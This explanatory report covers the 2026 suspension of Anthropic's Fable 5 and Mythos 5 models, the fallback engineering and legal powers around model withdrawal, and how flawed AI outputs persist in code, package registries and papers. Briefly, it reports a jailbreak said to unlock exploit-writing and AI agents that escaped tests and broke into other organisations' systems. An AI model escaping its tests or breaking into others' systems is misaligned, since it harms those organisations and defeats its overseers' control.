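On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic returned Fable 5 to its own services on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

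Anthropic said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that they did soon afterwards. At least one, Amazon Bedrock, was partly working on the first day. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer in Japan describes getting an answer through one of Bedrock's access routes on July 1, while two others returned errors. Whether an integrator on Bedrock could use the model that day may therefore have depended on the access route.

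### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government has not published its evidence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites news reports that a US company had warned officials of a way round the model's safeguards. This bypass could reportedly give users full access to the model's ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The company was Amazon. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning.

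Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it while the government and Anthropic argued about the evidence.

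Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said the same standard would stop almost every new model launch. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

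Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not unusually dangerous. The tests can't rule out that the same technique would have unlocked something worse, and the government may have known more than it told Anthropic. But Anthropic says government researchers later praised the original safeguards, which makes the case for an immediate shutdown look weaker.

### When the model in the code no longer exists

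Willison's script received a "not found" error with a message recommending Opus 4.8. A person can follow that advice, but most programs only check the error code, then run whatever error handling the integrator wrote months earlier.

| What the software does | What the customer gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports the error | No answer | An obvious outage |
| Repeats the request to the same model | A delay, then no answer | Wasted time, because the model is gone |
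| Falls back to another model | An answer from the substitute | Limits on requests, and behaviour nobody has tested |
| Hides the error | An empty or standard reply | Wrong results that nobody notices |

Retrying a request makes sense when a server is briefly overloaded but not after a model has been withdrawn, so the code has to treat the two errors differently.

Retries can also overwhelm the substitute. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which software moved 100 simultaneous requests from a failed provider to Google's Gemini. Gemini accepted a few and refused the rest for exceeding its limit. The software retried every refused request after exactly two seconds, so they all arrived together again, and the resulting thousands of requests a minute crashed the system. *ContinuityBench* recommends random waiting times, which spread the requests out and prevent the crash but don't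 raise the limit. If the substitute accepts 15 requests a minute, as in the paper's example of a free account, 100 customers will need almost seven minutes to get through.

A fallback that works can hide a drop in quality. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested systems that send requests to a small model first and pass some on to a larger one. When the researchers made the large model unavailable, at least 99% of requests still got an answer, because the system could return the small model's attempt. But the best score among five routing methods fell from 0.72 to 0.66. If that score were the share of correct answers, a product with 10,000 requests a day would give about 550 more wrong answers a day, and a monitor that counted only missing replies would show almost nothing unusual.

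Fallback code is also hard to trust because it seldom runs. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that a bug in such code can stay hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works. An integrator can avoid this by sending a small share of traffic to the substitute model all the time. If a product handles 10,000 requests a day, a 1% share gives the integrator 100 answers a day to check, and the integrator will soon notice if the substitute has itself been retired.

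AWS recommends that agents fall back from the main tool to a second one, then to a reduced service and finally to a person. It advises keeping this order in one shared list instead of in each agent's code, so that an engineer can change it for every agent at once.

### What the suspension did to businesses

The most detailed complaint came from Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. Legion sued the US government on June 23. It said it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development", and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had good reason to describe the damage in strong terms, since it was asking a court to suspend the order, and the coverage gives no figure for lost sales. Legion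 could still use Opus 4.8, as it presumably had before June 9, but it argued that a few weeks without the best model would put it permanently behind its competitors.

The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A withdrawal that cuts off outside testers can delay efforts to find out how serious the flaw is.

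Other companies had a much easier time. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, moved all its customers' agents and workflows from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* says that the agents and workflows kept running with "zero downtime" and that customers didn't need to do anything. Cosmic is praising its own product here, and it doesn't mention whether the answers got worse. After Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back, so a customer who missed the announcement could have used the substitute for months.

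In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for both direct and indirect calls, and to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. The firm was particularly concerned about products that adopt the latest model automatically, which could have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 and failed on June 12. A product pinned to Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected. The firm also warned that a substitute may need its own review if a company has made promises to customers about data handling or has to validate its software.

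The suspension was a mild test because integrators had had only three days to build on Fable 5, and most could return to a model they had used the week before. Withdrawing the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o overnight would affect products that have relied on it for more than two years, including some that no longer have anyone who understands their prompts.

### Why a provider may keep a flawed model running

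Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is flawed. If the provider switches the model off and no product has a substitute, 10,000 requests fail for every flawed answer prevented, however long the suspension lasts. If tested fallbacks handle 95% of requests, 500 fail for every flawed answer prevented. But the substitute may share the flaw, and if it repeats a third of the flawed answers, the ratio rises to about 730 to one.

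The provider also suffers much of the damage from an outage, through lost fees and angry customers, while a flawed answer usually harms someone using an integrator's product. A provider that considered only its own losses would therefore keep running some models it ought to withdraw. Tested fallbacks reduce this bias, especially if the substitute is another of the provider's models. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 in its error message, which gave customers a reason to stay with the company.

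Fallbacks already help with ordinary faults. On July 16, 2026, a problem at an outside provider caused errors in GitHub Copilot's version of Fable 5 for about four and a half hours. The error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 31%. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose.

A withdrawal is harder to handle than a fault like this, because every integrator needs a substitute at the same time. If two models each receive 10 million requests a day and one disappears, the other may receive 20 million. A provider that wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly needs spare machines for the replacement, because it can't use the machines that ran the withdrawn model until it has loaded the replacement onto them.

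Replacing a flawed version disrupts users less than switching it off. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it restored the previous one, so ChatGPT stayed available. The Fable 5 case doesn't show how serious a flaw must be for a provider to choose a complete shutdown, because Anthropic had little choice after the government's letter.

### Who can order a withdrawal

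The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It did not formally order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the market. Kessler told Congress that other departments don't have to review such letters, as they do licence applications. A government can therefore act within hours, but fewer people check the decision.

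Whether the department had this power is disputed. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that an AI model with both civilian and military uses is exactly the kind of technology they are meant to control. Mayer Brown points out that the same bureau concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have it.

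Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a possible defence based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is weak. The defence is that if users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. But programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version.

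The European Commission has a more explicit power under *Article 93* of the AI Act, which allows it to ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The law uses the word "request", but the Commission can enforce its powers with fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

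The AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had so far "only sent requests for information", which means the Commission had not yet ordered a withdrawal.

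The European Commission may be slow to use its enforcement powers. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal technical discussions the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Lawyers also question how far the Act applies to the current cases, because those cases concern internal tests and the Act exempts research. According to Uuk, several European organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in November to use the full range of measures, up to removal from the market.

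The American power is fast, but it depends on a national security argument that is unlikely to cover a model that gives wrong drug doses. Article 93 does not limit withdrawals to national security cases, but the Commission has not yet shown how quickly it can act.

### Copies that keep running

No government can recall a model from every computer that holds a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them once they are public. The Commission could ask a developer to withdraw an open model, and the developer could delete the download page, but copies already on other machines would keep working.

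Downloadable models also limit what shutting down a hosted model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, comes from Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If people can download a model with the ability that worries a government, they can keep using it after a rival model in the United States is switched off.

Many of the copies now differ from the original. The 161 base models in Ma and colleagues' Hugging Face data averaged more than 600 descendants each. Developers make new models from old ones in several ways, and each method passes on flaws differently.

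| Method | What the new model gets | Likely effect on a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the original weights, which further training then adjusts | Often remains, unless the new training happens to correct it |
| Merging | A combination of weights from related models | Likely to remain if all of them have it; may weaken if only one does |
| Distillation | Only what the original's answers reveal | Can pass on if it appears often enough in those answers |

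Earlier findings are consistent with this, though none measures how often a dangerous flaw survives. Hopkins and colleagues' image classifiers still showed effects of the base model's training after fine-tuning. Averaging two patches undid Arif and colleagues' repair for toxic language, and references to goblins got into the training data for GPT-5.5.

A rare flaw may not survive distillation. If a developer trains a new model on a million answers from an older one, and one in 10,000 is flawed, the training data contains 100 bad examples. The new model may learn little from them if they are random errors, but it could learn a consistent mistake if all 100 answer the same kind of question.

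Anyone who runs their own copy of a model's weights avoids faults in the provider's servers but doesn't get the provider's classifiers. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone could have run the model without the cybersecurity classifiers, and the improved classifier of June 2026 would have protected only the people who chose to install it.

Without a shutdown date, users can be exposed to a flaw for years. Suppose that copies of an open model handle a million requests a day when a correction comes out, that one answer in 10,000 is flawed, and that use then falls by half each year. The copies would produce about 53,000 more flawed answers, half of them after the first year. A hosted model with the same traffic, shut down 60 days after the correction, would produce at most 6,000.

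### Repairs that anyone can make

Open weights also help when something goes wrong. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, as Gorbett and colleagues did with 15 open models, and anyone with the skill can train a correction without waiting for the developer. A hospital that finds wrong doses in its copy's output could test a repair to the weights on its own cases and install it the same day, which a commercial API would not allow.

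A company that runs its own copy of a model is also safe from a sudden suspension. An integrator using a downloaded model on June 12 would have noticed nothing. This protects a business if the suspension order is a mistake, but it also lets a careless business keep using the model when the order is justified.

The argument for open repair is strongest for organisations with engineers who understand the model. Many others download a finished version and may never examine it. If somebody publishes a good correction for a base model with 600 descendants, each descendant may need its own version of the correction and its own tests, because fine-tuning has changed the weights. Even if the makers of 80% of them did this work, about 120 flawed models would remain, and whoever published the correction would have no list of their users.

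## Flawed outputs that remain after the model is fixed

Shutting down a flawed model prevents new bad answers but leaves the old ones wherever people have saved them. Correcting the weights doesn't change a price in an email, a function in a program or a reference in a journal article. Somebody has to find and correct each one separately.

Flawed outputs are hard to find because copying usually removes the evidence of where they came from. An API response includes the model's name, but in a separate field from the answer. If the product's code saves only the text, or a person pastes it into a document, the name is lost. The text itself contains little evidence of its origin. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, note that AI-written code closely resembles human code in syntax, style and logic.

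### Insecure code in public projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code in 6,299 popular GitHub projects. They found 302,579 commits that one of five coding assistants had marked with its name. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each commit to look for known kinds of mistakes.

About 9% of the commits added at least one problem, and 1.7% added a security problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% only made the code harder to maintain, 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. Some of the security problems were risky coding practices that an attacker could not yet exploit. The researchers then checked which problems were still in the latest version of each project.

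| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group has slightly more problems left than the newest, whereas it would have the fewest if programmers removed problems at a steady rate. This suggests that programmers fix most problems early and seldom return to the rest. However, the groups come from different projects and periods. The table also combines all three kinds of problem, so security flaws alone may last longer or be fixed sooner. The study compares the assistants only with one another, not with human programmers, whose mistakes may last just as long.

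*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 public files that programmers had attributed to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. About 12% contained a recognisable type of security weakness. This is much higher than 1.7%, but a whole file usually contains more code than a single commit changes.

A flaw in one model should leave similar mistakes in otherwise unrelated projects. Wang, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, where nearly identical insecure code appeared in unrelated places. The defects lasted longer and spread to more files and projects when reviewers checked the code only superficially. The researchers used software to guess which code was AI-written, so people may have written some of the code they labeled as AI-written.

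Even when a commit names the assistant, it may not identify the snapshot. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues count all versions of Claude together, so their data can't show which code came from a flawed version. Corrections are even harder to trace. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) describes a search of public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" that produced only 914 commits to inspect. Programmers have presumably fixed far more AI mistakes without recording where they came from.

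### Package names that become dangerous later

Programmers install code packages by name from public registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. At first this does little harm, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under it, a practice called slopsquatting. Installation instructions can therefore become dangerous after the model that wrote them has been retired.

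Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so switching provider would not reliably protect a programmer from those.

People registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, one of them with malware. The motives behind most of the others are unknown, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the stores removed it.

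A name that already exists is more dangerous to a careless programmer because the installation succeeds. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports on coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as suspect, and about half of those names were already on PyPI. One was "skimage", but programmers normally want the package called scikit-image. The classifier judged these packages by their descriptions and other details, so its flags don't prove that the packages were malicious.

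### Invented references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some real references always fail such a check, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They estimate that in 2025, authors added 146,932 invented references to the four collections studied.

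Most invented references got through existing checks. On one large preprint site, 78.8% got past the moderators. In a set of 2,241 biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) counted 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers published since January 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The total is far smaller than Zhao and colleagues' because the audit covered one collection and included only references that could be checked against an identifier. AI may not have written all the invented references, since fraudulent paper mills produce them too.

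Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the affected papers remained uncorrected, which means publishers had acted on about 45. Many of the papers were only months old, so publishers had had little time. But Topaz warned in HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* that other papers already cite some of the invented works. Topaz told Retraction Watch in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

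Researchers disagree about whether journals should retract every paper with an invented reference. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want them to, partly to make authors more careful. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, and 91% of the affected papers had no more than two. Retracting every affected paper would remove some sound results, but journals will take longer to clear the backlog if they investigate each case.

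### Court records and Wikipedia

The number of new errors can fall while the total keeps rising. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database contains 2,334 court cases involving invented material. Charlotin recorded 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models for the decline.

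Free models may not have contributed much to it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on the same legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher share than some earlier models did. The database also includes only errors that a court noticed. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* describes a Quebec decision in which the court's own reasons appear to cite invented cases, though nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

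Legal publishers have shown that a quick clean-up is possible. In 2023 a New York judge punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of them, *Varghese*, to the decision as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported its text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an unsearchable image without links and added a warning. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, as an example of the danger. But this was a single, famous error, and two companies controlled the most important copies.

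Wikipedia's errors take more work because the cited sources often exist. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, used detection software to check 3,078 articles by participants in its programmes and found 178 that appeared to contain AI-written text. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds of these contained claims that did not appear in the cited sources. About half the organisation's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles, probably far more time than the editors had spent writing them.

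### How old outputs get into new models

Old outputs can reach new models through the public websites where developers gather text and code. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that models have now written a significant part of that material, so an invented reference in a free online paper can become training data. Developers also deliberately train new models on older models' answers, and can pass on a habit if they don't filter them. The example answers used to train GPT-5.5, for instance, contained many mentions of goblins.

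Outdated programming advice is a small, measurable example. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, has replaced `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()` and plans to remove the old function. Models that learned from older code still recommend it. The old function often still runs, so programmers may not notice the problem. If they publish their code, the next model has one more outdated example to learn from.

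*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library functions GPT-3.5 suggested in a test were outdated. GPT-3.5's successors may do better. Lin and colleagues also tested three small coding models by giving them the beginnings of functions that human programmers had completed using the new version of a library function. In more than 900 cases for each model, the model used the old version in all three attempts.

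Researchers compared two ways to stop a model from suggesting outdated functions. One checks each finished answer against a list of outdated functions, replaces any it finds and has the model rewrite the rest, which makes answers slower. The other changes some of the model's weights. The best existing method for doing this also altered unrelated answers, so the researchers changed only the parts of the model most tied to the outdated function. Both repairs improve the model's future answers, but neither removes outdated functions from code already online.

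A model may also pick up a trait that its training data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue number sequences. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it sometimes began to favour cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a small open model.

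If flaws can spread this way, deleting every visible example from the training data may not stop them. However, the 2026 paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so tests on open models can't establish whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o.

### The dispute over model collapse

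Some researchers worry that training on AI text will damage models in general. Model collapse is the decline in quality that occurs when developers train each generation of models on the output of earlier ones. Each model learns from a limited sample and gets some patterns slightly wrong, and the next model learns those errors and adds its own.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified type of data, that collapse is inevitable if developers replace all the real data with AI output at every generation, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying proof that making as little as 0.1% of the data synthetic can stop a model from improving.

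Experiments with large models have been more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily make a model worse, and that some kinds, mixed with natural text, could improve it. Training on textbook-style synthetic text did produce some signs of collapse. Results from one round don't establish what happens after ten, and the proofs depend on assumptions that may not match how developers choose their data. *Context Collapse* cites an objection that researchers use the term "collapse" for several different failures.

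Most of this evidence supports keeping plenty of real data in the training set, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also recommends. But that doesn't protect a model from inheriting a specific mistake. A new model can be better than its predecessor on average and still have learned the same wrong dose from it. To prevent this, the developer has to find the bad examples and either remove them or outweigh them with correct ones.

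### How many flawed items remain after a year

The number of flawed items in storage depends on how fast a model adds them and how fast people remove them. Suppose that products built on a flawed model save 100 flawed items a day, or 3,000 a month, for ten months before the provider releases a correction. All these inputs are illustrative. If people find and remove a share r of the existing items each month, the number left n months after the fix is

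3,000 × [1 − (1 − r)¹⁰] / r × (1 − r)ⁿ

The formula assumes that every product switches to the corrected model at once. The last column of the table assumes instead that use of the old version falls steadily to zero over six months.

| Removed each month | Items at the time of the fix | A year later, if everyone switches at once | A year later, if switching takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,700 | 25,400 | 33,600 |
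| 5% | 24,100 | 13,000 | 18,600 |
| 20% | 13,400 | 900 | 2,100 |

If integrators switch slowly and the removal rate is 1%, there are more flawed items a year after the fix than on the day it was released. At 20%, few remain in either case, but more than half of those in the last column were produced after the fix.

Assuming a steady removal rate may be too optimistic. If people quickly removed 77% of the items and never found the rest, as the GitHub data loosely suggest, about 6,900 of the original 30,000 would remain indefinitely. Removing 5% a month would leave about as many after two years, but only 3,800 after three.

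Copying slows the decline further. If people remove 5% of the items each month but make as many new copies as they remove, the total doesn't fall.

### Finding and correcting old outputs

Each of the main clean-up methods depends on something that somebody had to arrange in advance.

| Method | What has to exist beforehand | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output logs | A record of each answer, the snapshot that wrote it and where the product saved it | Copies that people made elsewhere |
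| Provenance marks | A label or hidden pattern added when the model wrote the output | Older outputs, and copies that have lost the mark |
| Targeted searches | A recognisable flaw and a reliable list to check against | Plausible mistakes that no list can reveal |
| Review by a newer model | Access to the old material, and tests that show whether a change breaks anything | Mistakes the new model would also make |

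Logs help most with a company's own records. If a product has saved 50,000 answers and its log shows that 8,000 came from the flawed snapshot, staff need to check only those 8,000. The company can rerun the original requests, as OpenAI advised after the image bug of September 2026, only if the log contains them too. Integrators can't count on the provider for copies, since it may delete them after 30 days or never keep any.

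Provenance marks can also work outside the company. When Liu, Widyasari and colleagues checked a sample of commits by hand, the assistant named in the label was correct in all 99 they could verify. Adding the snapshot's name to that label would take almost no effort and would let programmers search for code from a flawed version. But programmers can delete these labels. A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the output, is harder to remove, but Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. It also can't mark code that already exists, and it is difficult to trace in fragments copied between platforms.

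Targeted searches can find flawed outputs without anyone knowing which model wrote them. A program can check every package name against PyPI, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that check citations against court records. In tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5 with search tools caught every non-existent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references. Free databases often leave out official page numbers, so a better model alone would not solve this.

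Searches for rare errors also produce many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the study, which had put the rate of invented references in surveys of AI research at 17%. After the researchers removed their own software's errors, the rate was about 0.14%. At that rate, if a detector caught every invented reference but wrongly flagged 1% of real ones, about seven in eight of the references it flagged would be real.

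Waiting can make the search less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. They also found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries created from other papers' references for works that nobody can find. As more authors copy an invented reference, it becomes more likely to pass a check like theirs.

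Publishing a list of known errors would help others search for them, but it could also help attackers choose package names to register. Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was public by accident for six months. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while two of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect from publication.

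Newer models can read far more old code than human reviewers can, and they can find mistakes nobody has listed. The evidence that they leave code safer is mixed. The AI-written commits that Liu, Widyasari and colleagues studied removed slightly more maintenance problems than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Those commits were mostly ordinary programming work, so a model asked to look for security flaws should do better. In one project, Copilot added a risky command and later helped a programmer remove it.

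The reviewer can also introduce new errors. After a court caught lawyers citing fake cases, they filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases (Masnick, 2026). Good tests can reveal whether a code repair has broken something, but they may not reveal a new security hole. A company can reduce that risk by running a separate security scanner on each change and asking a programmer to approve the ones that handle passwords, payments or outside input.
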